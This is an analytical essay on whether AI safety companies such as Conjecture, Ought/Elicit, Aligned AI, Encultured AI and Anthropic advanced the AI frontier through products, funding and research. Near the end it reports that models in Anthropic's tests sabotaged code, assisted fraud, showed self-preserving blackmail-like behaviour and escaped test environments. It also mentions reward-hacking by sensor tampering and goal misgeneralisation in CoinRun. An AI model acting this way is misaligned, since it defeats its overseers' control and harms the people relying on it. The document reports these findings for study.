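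The move fits the argument Conjecture's executives made in 2023 that critics should push for a ban on superintelligence. Leahy's recent posts on the discussion site LessWrong promote that campaign. One post reports on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban developing superintelligent AI in the United States.

### Did Conjecture advance the frontier?

Nothing that Conjecture is known to have sold or published advanced the frontier. Verbalize competed with established services, and Tactics organized calls to existing models. By the time of the roadmap, the company's leaders were citing Voyager, an outside research project, as an inspiration. Voyager used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing small programs, saving the useful ones and building new ones from them. Leahy and Alfour wanted to build something similar that people could oversee.

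The company's own language models leave more room for doubt. Leahy wrote in 2024 that Conjecture had built state-of-the-art models and had run, and broken, supercomputers, but he gave no model sizes or scores. "State-of-the-art" can mean among the best models of a given size, which would be compatible with Conjecture's promise not to go beyond the state of the art. Its known investment of about $10 million could hardly have paid for a series of models that beat those of the largest developers.

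Conjecture's secrecy makes the public record less informative than it would be for most startups, because an infohazard policy that worked would leave such an empty record. But a discovery that stayed secret did not help other developers. A discovery could have reached them through a leak or a departing employee, and many of the interpretability researchers did leave after the company changed direction, but there is no public example of such a transfer. Conjecture's effect on the frontier was therefore probably close to zero, though this estimate is somewhat more uncertain than the company's size would suggest.

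### What the money paid for

Conjecture published most of its early research before it had anything to sell, so investors paid for nearly all of that research. The critics knew of at least 22 employees, and a commenter thought about eight people had worked on the public research, not all of them full time. If about seven more worked on products, a similar number remained for infrastructure, policy and administration. These rough figures come from different people, but they suggest that well under half of the staff worked on the public research.

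That research concentrated at first on how language models work. The main results that readers discussed were these:

- *Simulators*, by two people who shared the pseudonym janus, described a language model as something that can imitate many different speakers and processes depending on the prompt. On this view, asking what "the model" wants can be a mistake, because it may be imitating someone who wants something else.
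- The polytope lens, from a team that included Sid Black and Lee Sharkey, divided a network's possible internal states into regions within which the network follows a simple rule. The idea was to interpret those regions instead of single artificial neurons.
- Work on sparse autoencoders, led by Sharkey, used a second, smaller program to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.
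- A related project applied singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, to tables of a model's weights. It breaks each table into separate directions that a researcher can examine one at a time.

*Conjecture (org)*, the Alignment Forum's list of the company's posts, also includes a study of a routine calculation inside language models and a survey of employees' views on human extinction. Another post on the forum, by Beren Millidge, gives basic facts about how language models change during training.

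The critics judged that all of Conjecture's research combined would not meet the standard for an academic workshop paper, and preferred the output of Redwood Research, which had a similar budget and staff. They found the framing in *Simulators* helpful, especially to newcomers, but not very original, and thought its boldest claims lacked evidence. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak.

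The commenter who had questioned the critics about investors was more favorable, saying that after the polytope project the company had worked in short sprints, publishing preliminary results and moving on if they were not promising enough. Three people might produce a post in two weeks, so the commenter thought it unfair to judge each post as a finished paper. The commenter also said that the work on sparse autoencoders and weight tables had led some independent researchers to change direction.

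The two sides also disagreed about how to judge research that aims for a rare large success. The commenter wanted to judge it by its process, since it usually has little to show until it succeeds. The critics replied that funders have to judge by something, and that $10 million and a staff of twenty was a lot to support on speculation. The critics have the stronger case on the budget, because although a three-person sprint is cheap, funders also pay for the unsuccessful sprints and the rest of the company.

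Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders has probably held up best. EleutherAI and people connected with Apollo Research later worked on the same tool, which is some evidence that Conjecture had picked a useful direction. But the company turned from interpretability to CoEm, which it considered more promising and easier to sell, and Sharkey was among those who left. Conjecture may therefore have lost some of its most useful research because of its product strategy, though Leahy presented the change as a scientific decision after many dead ends.

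Some of the money went to people outside the company. Conjecture acted as fiscal sponsor, a legal and financial host, for the London activities of MATS and ARENA, two programs that train alignment researchers. In 2022 it also ran an incubator called Refine, which aimed to produce independent researchers with original ideas but does not seem to have met its goals. Conjecture also spent money on a conference in Japan and on talks with policymakers. The conference and the training programs could have had lasting effects on who works on alignment, but nobody has measured those effects.

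Leahy later became doubtful about the research that outsiders had found most useful. In a talk at MIT, which he summarized on LessWrong, he argued that there were major barriers to using interpretability to make very capable AI safer, and that by default it would probably do more harm than good. If he is right, some of Conjecture's research counts as a harm, as capability spillover does. The companies that now sell interpretability tools depend on his being wrong, and most interpretability researchers would disagree with him.

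## Ought, Aligned AI and Encultured AI, which did not sell large models of their own

Conjecture meant to build products on its own language models but ended up selling a tool for running other companies' models. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, relied on other companies' models from early on. Its product, Elicit, finds scientific papers and extracts answers from them. Aligned AI and Encultured AI, both founded in 2022, also tried to build a business without selling a large model. None of the three had a rival to GPT-3 whose weights it could openly release, so any spillover had to be less direct.

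### Supervising steps instead of answers

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought after a research post at Stanford. He had considered starting a company but thought it was too early, he said in an April 2024 Latent Space interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. Ought's early experiments used people in place of AI. One person read a whole text, and another, who had read much less of it, evaluated the first person's work. This imitated a future in which an AI system has read far more than whoever is checking it.

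The experiments led to the idea behind Elicit, which Ought (2022) explained in an April essay. Ought wanted to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. The system would divide a task into steps that a person can follow, as Conjecture's cognitive emulation later did, and Ought would train and check each step separately. Most developers instead train the whole system at once to produce final results that score well, and its internal parts take whatever form helps the score.

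In *AMA*, a public question session in August 2022, Ought's staff gave the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither its participants nor its researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. The system splits this into a question about the participants and a question about the researchers. The question about participants leads to whether there was a placebo, and then to whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A model can answer that last question with a confidence level and the relevant phrases, and a person can check the answer by reading the paragraph.

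Ought worked this way for two reasons. First, some of the most important questions have no outcomes to train on. A forecast of a policy's effects over thirty years can't be scored in time to be useful for training, but a person can judge today whether each step of the reasoning is sound. Second, a system trained to get high scores may eventually get them in ways its developers would hate, such as tampering with the sensors that measure its performance. It has less opportunity to do this if people understand the role of each of its parts.

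Ought acknowledged the main weakness of step-by-step systems in the essay. A developer can almost always improve the score on any single measure of success by training the whole system together, but this destroys the separate meaning of the parts. Researchers in image recognition and language processing began with structured systems and later abandoned them. Ought hoped that step-by-step systems would be good enough for developers to choose them for important decisions once the dangers of the alternative became obvious. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that this approach was the best use of limited human supervision, and thought people might do better to use it to specify the desired outcome more precisely.

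A participant in the question session raised a different problem. The small models might themselves be misaligned, and even if they weren't, the collection might become very effective at something nobody wanted. Ought replied that smaller models have less capacity to hide a scheme, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect good feedback. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about individual models, but it does less to address the concern about the collection, because a system can carry out every step correctly while following a bad plan.

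### Elicit as the test

Ought decided to build a product at the start of 2021, partly because when an experiment on dividing up reasoning failed, its staff could not tell whether the method was bad or they had picked the wrong task. They could have chosen essays, exam questions or film reviews, and the results seemed to depend heavily on the choice. A product with real users would show which tasks mattered.

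Elicit began as a forecasting assistant. Its makers found that people failed to make good forecasts mostly because they lacked research, so they turned it into a general research assistant. The people who signed up overwhelmingly asked for help reviewing scientific literature. By spring 2022, according to *The Plan for Elicit*, Elicit's literature review combined about ten smaller tasks.

Product work and alignment work overlapped in one of Elicit's tasks, which was to read a paper's abstract and write one sentence answering the user's question. GPT-3 could have copied the best sentence from the abstract, but it sometimes made up a claim instead. Ought called this a case of a capable but unaligned model. Ought then fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of good answers, which made the sentences more relevant but at first increased the number of invented claims. Several more rounds with better examples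 reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which Ought still considered unacceptable.

Later in 2022 the team wanted Elicit to summarize several papers at once, but the largest model available to them invented facts and attributed findings to the wrong papers. According to a footnote to Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders*, the team got around this by having the model reason in steps and by splitting up the task. This is some evidence for Ought's approach, and the product directly created the need for that approach. The evidence may be short-lived, though, since a stronger model might have managed the summary without the task being split up.

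A test would give the same questions to a step-by-step system and to one trained end to end, with equal budgets, and count both the errors and how many of them users caught. Ought said it would probably run a formal evaluation of Elicit at some point, perhaps a randomized trial. The number of users cannot replace such an evaluation, since people may come to Elicit because the underlying models have improved or because it searches more papers than they can.

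The product also sometimes conflicted with the research. Ought's staff said in the question session that giving users what they most wanted sometimes taught the staff nothing new about alignment, and that the best way to solve some product problems might be "to scale up the models". They thought combining the product with research had done more good than harm so far, but expected it to be harder to make good choices as a for-profit company.

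### From charity to company

Thirteen months later, Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, and most of the staff moved there (Ought, 2023). The decision to sell was made by an independent board of Owen Cotton-Barratt and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Owain Evans, none of whom had a conflict of interest in the new company. They consulted nonprofit lawyers and had the property valued by an outside party. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for some years, though it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors.

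The board took unusual care over the sale, but the sale reversed the usual argument for products, which is that they pay for research, as Conjecture planned. At Ought, money given to a research charity paid for software, and the charity then stopped posting updates. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Ought, Inc* (2023), recorded $358,000 in general support as late as July 2023. In January 2026 the newest update on Ought's website was still the spin-off, so Elicit's profits, if it has any, had probably not revived the charity's research.

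Elicit itself grew quickly. All the user counts in this table come from Ought or Elicit.

| Date | Monthly users | Investment announced |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Over 1,500 | none |
| August 2022 | About 10,000 | none |
| September 2023 | Over 200,000 | $9 million |
| February 2025 | More than 400,000 | $22 million, at a $100 million valuation |

The hosts of the April 2024 interview said that Elicit had also reached $1 million in revenue after four months, but they did not specify whether this was money already received or a yearly rate.

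Elicit's user base changed as it grew. In spring 2022 at least 8% of users, about 120 people, had ties to effective altruism or the overlapping rationalist community, which has long worried about AI risk. Researchers at CSET, a think tank that studies AI policy, had cited Elicit in three publications. If the group with ties to those communities had grown tenfold by 2025, it would have made up 0.3% of users. Elicit's 2026 website lists pharmaceuticals, academia, medical technology and consumer goods as its industries. Its main paid feature for health researchers automates parts of systematic reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of the studies on a question. UBC Wiki, a university librarians' guide, repeats the company's claim that this saves up to 80% of the time without losing accuracy, but raises concerns about the underlying technology.

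Safety still affects how Elicit designs its product more than which customers it chooses. In October 2023 Elicit said it contributed to AI safety by helping people reason well about important decisions and by showing other companies that step-by-step systems work. A follow-up in February 2024, *Discovering Alignment Windfalls Reduces AI Risk*, argued that some safety methods improve a product enough to cover their own cost. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning* (June 2026), the founders still described supervision of the process as central to Elicit. Ought wanted to let people trace a claim back to the paper it came from, and pharmaceutical companies can do this with Elicit.

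Elicit's link to alignment research has weakened. When the company announced its 2025 investment, it wrote about helping institutions through an economic upheaval that AI might cause as early as 2027, and did not mention alignment. Better decisions by institutions could reduce the risk from AI, but that depends on who uses the tool and for what, and Elicit has published little that would let an outsider measure the benefit.

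The other hope was that Elicit's example would change how frontier developers build their systems. According to the description of the June 2026 interview, frontier models are growing "more powerful but less transparent", which suggests that the leading developers have not followed that example.

### Would Elicit speed up AI research?

In the 2022 question session, someone asked Ought whether it thought Elicit would not meaningfully speed up research on artificial general intelligence. The questioner was unsure whether faster technological progress was good. No reply from Ought appears under the question.

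Ought came closest to an answer in other exchanges. Another participant asked whether Ought's staff believed they weren't advancing capabilities relevant to general intelligence. The staff replied that their case for safety did not depend on Elicit only giving advice, which left the question about capabilities open. They were clearer about misuse, saying they could monitor and restrict how people used the tool. The participant then asked whether Ought would reconsider the product if it could not do that, and that question also has no visible reply.

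Ought's best defense, which its essay calls differential capabilities, is that a tool can speed up everybody and still be worth having if it helps the right people most. AI was going to improve anyway, and by default it would improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. Ought wanted to shift the balance toward tasks with slower feedback, such as policy, long-range forecasting and alignment research.

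A literature search helps a capabilities researcher about as much as an alignment researcher. In its September 2023 funding announcement, Elicit named OpenAI among the organizations whose staff used the product. It also gave a sample question about which datasets researchers had used to study logical reasoning, and someone training a better language model might well want the answer.

Elicit could speed up capabilities research by saving its customers time on their own work, even if it never published a method or built a model. A rough calculation suggests how large this effect might be. Ought reported in 2022 that users saved one to two hours a week. That spring, about a tenth of monthly users used Elicit on more than five days a month. If that share still held among the 400,000 users of 2025, and 1% of all users worked on general AI capabilities (an invented figure, and probably a generous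 one), then 400 people would each save about an hour and a half a week. Together they would save 600 hours a week, equal to the work of 15 full-time researchers, spread over many universities and companies.

The effect on the frontier must be far smaller than a head count of fifteen researchers implies. Elicit worked best on questions about how one thing affects another, the kind that medical and social researchers ask. Reading papers also seldom holds up frontier developers, who are more often short of processors. And a researcher without Elicit would use another search tool or a general chatbot, so most of the 600 hours would be saved anyway. Any estimate of how much Elicit helps alignment researchers needs the same discount.

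That estimate concerns Elicit as a tool for finding and reading papers. The company's ambitions have since grown. In August 2026, Byun discussed on the KQED television program *What Happens When AI Does The Science?* (2026) whether connecting large amounts of research could let AI make discoveries that people would miss. A system that could do this for machine learning would cause much more serious spillover than a faster literature review.

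### What Elicit pays the owners of the models

Elicit also helps fund frontier AI development by paying for the models it uses. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) described a product that called many models for different jobs, some Ought's own and some belonging to other companies. Ought was one of the first customers to fine-tune GPT-3.

Cottier put OpenAI's 2022 prices at $4,000 for 150 million words. If each of Elicit's 10,000 monthly users in August 2022 had a model generate 15,000 words a month (an invented number), the bill would have been $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year, about a thousandth of Cottier's estimate of the cost of the whole GPT-3 project. The same use by 400,000 people at the same prices would cost $1.9 million a year.

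Only part of such a payment goes into a stronger model. The supplier spends some of it on running processors to answer the requests, and some of the rest on other things. Some of Elicit's users would otherwise have bought a chatbot subscription from the same supplier. If each of these three factors halves the amount, $240,000 a year is left. This is 2% of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run, which was cheap by later standards.

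The real number could be several times higher or lower. Prices per word have fallen since 2022, but a thorough search now involves reading far more text. Splitting every question into many small ones requires many calls to a model, though small steps can often run on smaller and cheaper models. Investors could have contributed at most $31 million this way, if Elicit had paid everything from its two funding rounds to a single supplier and kept nothing for salaries. That is still less than the $49 million that Cottier estimated for GPT-3.

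Elicit's payments for models have almost certainly not advanced frontier AI enough to matter. Alignment startups are also a small share of the companies that rent models, so a frontier developer would hardly notice if all of them stopped paying.

A company that rents models also benefits when its suppliers make them more capable, which could make it slower to support a pause. The product builders' post advised designing features that would benefit from more powerful models, since the weaknesses of existing ones were going to recede. This was sensible planning, and Ought could profit from it without training any models.

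### Aligned AI and the coin

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on alignment at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman in 2022. They meant to sell a method, which they called concept extrapolation, for making AI systems pursue the right goal in unfamiliar situations.

The computer game CoinRun shows the problem Aligned AI wanted to solve. A character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an AI player on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin elsewhere. The player still jumped over the obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards during training, so the player had not learned which one the researchers intended.

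Concept extrapolation tries to keep both possibilities open:

1. The system looks for several different goals that would all explain the rewards it received in training.
2. In a new situation, it checks whether those goals still recommend the same action.
3. If they conflict, it works out which goal fits the designers' intention, acts in a way that satisfies all of them, or asks a person.

Aligned AI later reported that a player trained with its method did better at finding the moved coin without receiving any new rewards. A player that only runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the success rate in this game includes some accidental successes. In an invented example, such a player gets the coin in 50 of 100 levels and an improved one gets it in 70. The improved player succeeds in 70% of levels but has fixed only 20 of the 50 failures. CoinRun is also unusually simple, because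 its two candidate goals are easy to tell apart. A goal like "help the patient" has many possible readings, and several of them will conflict in most new situations.

Concept extrapolation is useful for capabilities as well as safety, because the problem it addresses often causes commercial AI to fail. A program trained to recognize tumors may instead have learned to recognize the hospital whose scanner produced most of the training images. If concept extrapolation made it look for tumors, the program would be safer, and its maker could sell it to other hospitals without collecting new data. Leahy had given the same warning about Conjecture's research.

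Armstrong and Gorman have a good reply to this. In CoinRun, the player's skills carried over well to the new levels, but its goal did not. Alignment researchers fear this combination most, because a skillful system with the wrong goal can do much more harm than a clumsy one. A method that corrects the goal without adding skill therefore improves the balance between safety and capability, even though it makes the product more valuable.

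Its most likely path of spillover is direct, through other developers adopting a published or licensed method. A frontier developer would gain from it only if the method worked on large language models at an acceptable cost, and a result in a small game is weak evidence that it would. The size of the effect depends on who adopted the method and how much retraining it saved them, and there is too little evidence on either to estimate it. The safety benefit is uncertain for the same reason. Both the spillover and the safety benefit are close to zero if nobody uses the method on a powerful system.

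### Encultured AI and the video game

Alignment researchers Andrew Critch and Nick Hay planned for Encultured AI to make a video game, a product even further from the language model business. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an August 2022 survey of the field, lists the company as newly announced, with about three people. It describes the company as targeting multipolar failure from a lack of coordination, which is a catastrophe that arises from interactions among many AI systems and institutions, possibly without any one of them going badly wrong.

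Critch and Hay hoped that researchers would use Encultured's game to test whether AI systems could fit in with human players and respect their customs. A game suits that problem better than a laboratory test of a single model, because many people and AI systems can share one simulated world. They can trade, cooperate or get in each other's way there, and a disaster harms nobody. Players would pay for entertainment, so the company would have income that did not depend on selling the AI itself.

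Encultured's plan could also have led to capability spillover, because a world that can test whether an AI system cooperates can also train one to do so, and developers want training environments with real people in them. If the game had become popular, its records of player behavior might have been worth more to a frontier developer than to the safety researchers it was meant for. Encultured could have limited this by controlling who connected a model to the game, but a company short of money would have been tempted to take frontier developers as customers. The author from Apollo Research gave a similar warning about safety evaluations.

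Encultured then left games for healthcare. By 2024 Critch was arguing that AI could gradually displace people, as companies run by machines traded mostly with each other and had less and less reason to keep the world fit for humans. Because healthcare requires attention to human bodies, he thought a strong AI-based healthcare industry would give part of the future economy a stake in human survival.

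This is a theory about which industries should adopt AI, and it doesn't depend on any particular discovery in alignment. Encultured is hard to assess by the standards that fit Conjecture or Ought, because its product is now supposed to do good directly and no longer has to fund or test research. Any spillover from the healthcare business would probably come through payments for other companies' models and new demand for medical AI. Because Encultured has only a few people, those payments would be smaller than Elicit's. The benefit Critch hopes for would come, if at all, only after AI had taken over much of the economy, and nothing Encultured has done so far can confirm or refute it.

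## Anthropic, whose product is the model itself

Anthropic trains the kind of language model that companies like Elicit rent. It sells access to Claude through subscriptions and an API, its safety researchers study Claude, and its engineers use Claude to write code. To improve its product, Anthropic has to improve a frontier model, so it cannot argue, as a small company might, that its work hardly affects the frontier.

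Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Several founders had helped develop scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing and data, and had led the work on GPT-3, so they had advanced the frontier before they started a safety company. Like Elicit, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

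### Why a safety company wanted frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay from March of that year, gives four reasons for doing safety research on the most capable systems:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue opposite sides for a judge. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles.
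- Researchers need to know how a method's results change as models grow, because they worry mainly about future models.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models will provide convincing evidence.

Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off. Research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

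These are good reasons for wanting access to large models, but weaker reasons for building the best one. In 2023 few researchers outside the leading developers had a comparable model to study. By autumn 2026 open models trailed closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Researchers willing to wait that long could run many of the same experiments on downloaded weights. But outsiders still can't study a frontier model during its training or fix it before customers get it. Anthropic also gave this kind of practical experience as a reason, writing that somebody has to know how to put safety research into real systems quickly.

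In his reading notes, *Anthropic*, Matuschak objected that the essay did not discuss anyone's incentives. In his view, the founders, funders and employees would all have enormous reasons to accelerate, so a claim that they would hold back needed a much longer argument.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Some outside researchers got access that year, before Claude was on sale, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy the model, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

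Anthropic's decision not to release a chatbot in the summer of 2022 is the clearest example of restraint in its history, and the company may have given up a lot by waiting. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. If Anthropic had released a chatbot in the summer, it might have started the same rush of users and investors up to five months earlier, and its product might have become the famous one. But the decision can have delayed the rush by about five months at most, because ChatGPT started it anyway.

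Some readers of the essay asked why Anthropic had then released Claude at all. In *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one wrote that if the purpose was to fund safety research, Anthropic should say so. Another recalled that the limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, which the commenter called Anthropic's biggest funder, and a month before Google invested $300 million. That timing suggests Anthropic needed new investors, but it is also consistent with Anthropic's explanation, since ChatGPT had just narrowed the gap.

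### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It did not promise to stay behind other developers.

Several people thought Anthropic had promised this privately. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the same forum, Dario Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen had a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As he remembered it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build frontier models for research, but release only its second-best models and wait for somebody else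 to raise the standard. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader said an employee had told them that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front, to avoid accelerating race dynamics.

All of this is recollection, and nobody has published a record of the conversations. Anthropic's written commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards as its own models became more capable, whereas keeping a promise not to lead would have meant comparing each model with its rivals before launch. Releasing a Claude far ahead of every competitor would have broken the promise people remembered but complied with the RSP, as long as the safeguards were good enough.

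Even the promise as Branwen remembered it applied to releases and not to training, so Anthropic could have kept it while having the most capable model in the world on its own machines.

### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic announced Claude 3, which it said "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". The company also said that Opus, the most capable version, outperformed its peers on most common tests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* contrasted this announcement with the assurance Moskovitz remembered and accused the company of lying about its plans.

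Anthropic's defenders replied that Claude 3 had hardly moved the frontier. Except on a test of very difficult science questions, it did not score much higher than the year-old GPT-4, and it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4. OpenAI also presumably had something stronger on the way. One commenter remembered Anthropic's strategy as thinking carefully about each release and advancing capabilities for the purpose of safety work, which is looser than a rule against advancing the state of the art.

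The public evidence does not show that anyone lied. The word "meaningfully" is vague, and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which is critical of Anthropic, acknowledges that there was never a hard public commitment. But a more modest complaint is justified, because several people came away from separate conversations with much the same belief, and Anthropic had still not clarified its commitments when it released its next major model. That belief probably helped Anthropic with investors and recruits who worried about a race.

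The defense based on test scores also leaves out part of the harm, because rivals respond to what they think a competitor has achieved. Announcing new industry records can add to race dynamics even when the actual lead is tiny.

Anthropic no longer stays behind the frontier, whatever it intended in 2022. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a long critique of the company, argues that Anthropic described later models as advancing the frontier but did not clearly acknowledge a change of policy. At the end of September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, with 58 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second, with 56. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. Such leads tend to be short, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic's models had gone through a rough patch against their rivals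 as recently as that summer.

### From $1 billion to $65 billion in nineteen months

Anthropic put its revenue run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025. It reached about $9 billion by the end of that year, $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion by the end of July, according to reports collected in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Over those nineteen months, it doubled about every three months on average.

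Booked revenue is lower than the run rate, because a run rate projects the latest sales over a whole year. The table's figures through June 2026 come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and the newest ones come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
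| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $184 million a day, almost four times Cottier's estimate of what the whole GPT-3 project cost. At that rate, Anthropic takes in as much every 80 minutes as Conjecture is known to have raised in total.

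Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. It cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A year earlier it had been 201% of revenue, so customers paid for only about half of the computing and investors had to cover the rest.

Much of the money goes to companies that develop AI themselves. Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion with Google, at least $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah. Google is a frontier developer, so Claude's customers help to pay for a rival's data centers. Anthropic's payments, unlike Elicit's, are large enough to influence how much computing capacity the industry builds. This effect is partly offset while capacity is scarce, because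 rivals cannot use the processors that Anthropic has rented. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply, but the offset will shrink as they build more.

Investors can also see from Anthropic's success that AI can be profitable. The company listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. AI stocks had been falling for weeks, and *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes an investment manager who thought the listing could be a turning point for the industry. The Nasdaq index rose by as much as 1.9% that morning, which NBC attributed to relief in AI stocks. OpenAI had planned to postpone its own listing until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic's. Some of the $81.3 billion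 might otherwise have gone to OpenAI, but a successful sale on this scale probably makes it easier for every frontier developer to raise money.

### How Claude helps to build Claude

Anthropic focused early on training its models to write code, which attracted business customers. Its own engineers also use the models to write and test software for experiments. A better coding model lets them do this faster, which helps them finish the next model sooner. Anthropic can then sell that model to customers and give it to its engineers.

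In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was shipping about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article on the report. Yet in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

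The two findings are compatible. Suppose that writing code used to take half the time needed to develop a model (an invented share) and now goes eight times as fast. The total time falls to

0.5 + 0.5 / 8 ≈ 0.56

of what it was, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next take as long as before. The real gain is probably smaller, because eight times as much code is not eight times as much useful work.

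A speedup below a doubling could still be very large. If AI made Anthropic's progress 1.5 times as fast, the company would do eighteen months' work in a year, gaining six months every year. Cottier put the upper limit for the effect of several open releases on the leading developers at one month. Anthropic reported both of its findings itself, and it had different incentives for each. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product multiplies an engineer's output, but a high estimate of acceleration in a safety document could oblige it to add costly safeguards.

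Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making this feedback the core of the business plan. Anthropic calls the feedback "closing the loop" and, on his reading, claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the same filing warned that using AI to speed up Anthropic's own research might make capabilities advance faster than the company can develop safety measures. Anthropic had expected something like this in 2023, when *Core views* gave two early examples of AI speeding up AI research. One was Anthropic's own safety method, Constitutional AI, which reduced the need for human feedback.

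### The pressure to train the next model

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If it released nothing for six months, it would have only older models to sell. Most customers would not leave immediately, because the 80% figure partly reflects existing customers switching to newer Claude models. But competitors would keep releasing models and cutting prices. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July 2026, Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells an open model for half the price of Opus 5.5.

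Anthropic's bills would not fall if its sales did. Customers who pay by use supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of them have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Amazon and Google also have influence over Anthropic as shareholders, suppliers and resellers of Claude. A supplier would have less reason to build data centers for the company if it doubted that Anthropic would sell its next model.

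For now, Anthropic can afford to pause for several months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it expected about $79 billion from the public share sale and $26 billion from a private sale to several technology companies. Together, these would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, before salaries and other costs. The decision to pause for that long would therefore be about market position. A pause of several years would be much harder to fund, because most of the $895 billion in commitments falls due later.

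Anthropic's legal structure limits what shareholders can demand. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Conjecture's critics had wanted that company to give outsiders power in a somewhat similar way. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Neither the founders nor the trust can make customers stay with an older model.

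Anthropic has sometimes accepted delay. It postponed the main training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve the model's protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. After four of its models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, it suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training. These decisions are fairly weak evidence that Anthropic does not always give in to commercial pressure, because a company has a commercial interest in preventing the theft of its main product, and a month is short compared with the year or two that Amodei now says could matter.

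### What the revenue pays for

Anthropic has teams for alignment, interpretability, security and the effects of AI on society, among other subjects. Franzen's breakdown of its costs doesn't list safety research separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the revenue funds safety research. Even a hypothetical 1% of the roughly $17 billion in operating expenses for the first half of 2026 would be $170 million, about 65 times Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to EleutherAI.

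Some of this research makes the product look worse. In Anthropic's controlled tests, advanced models have sabotaged code and assisted with fraud. The company also warned investors that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", including behavior resembling blackmail. A business concerned only with sales would have little reason to look for such results, although it would have to disclose serious risks once it knew of them.

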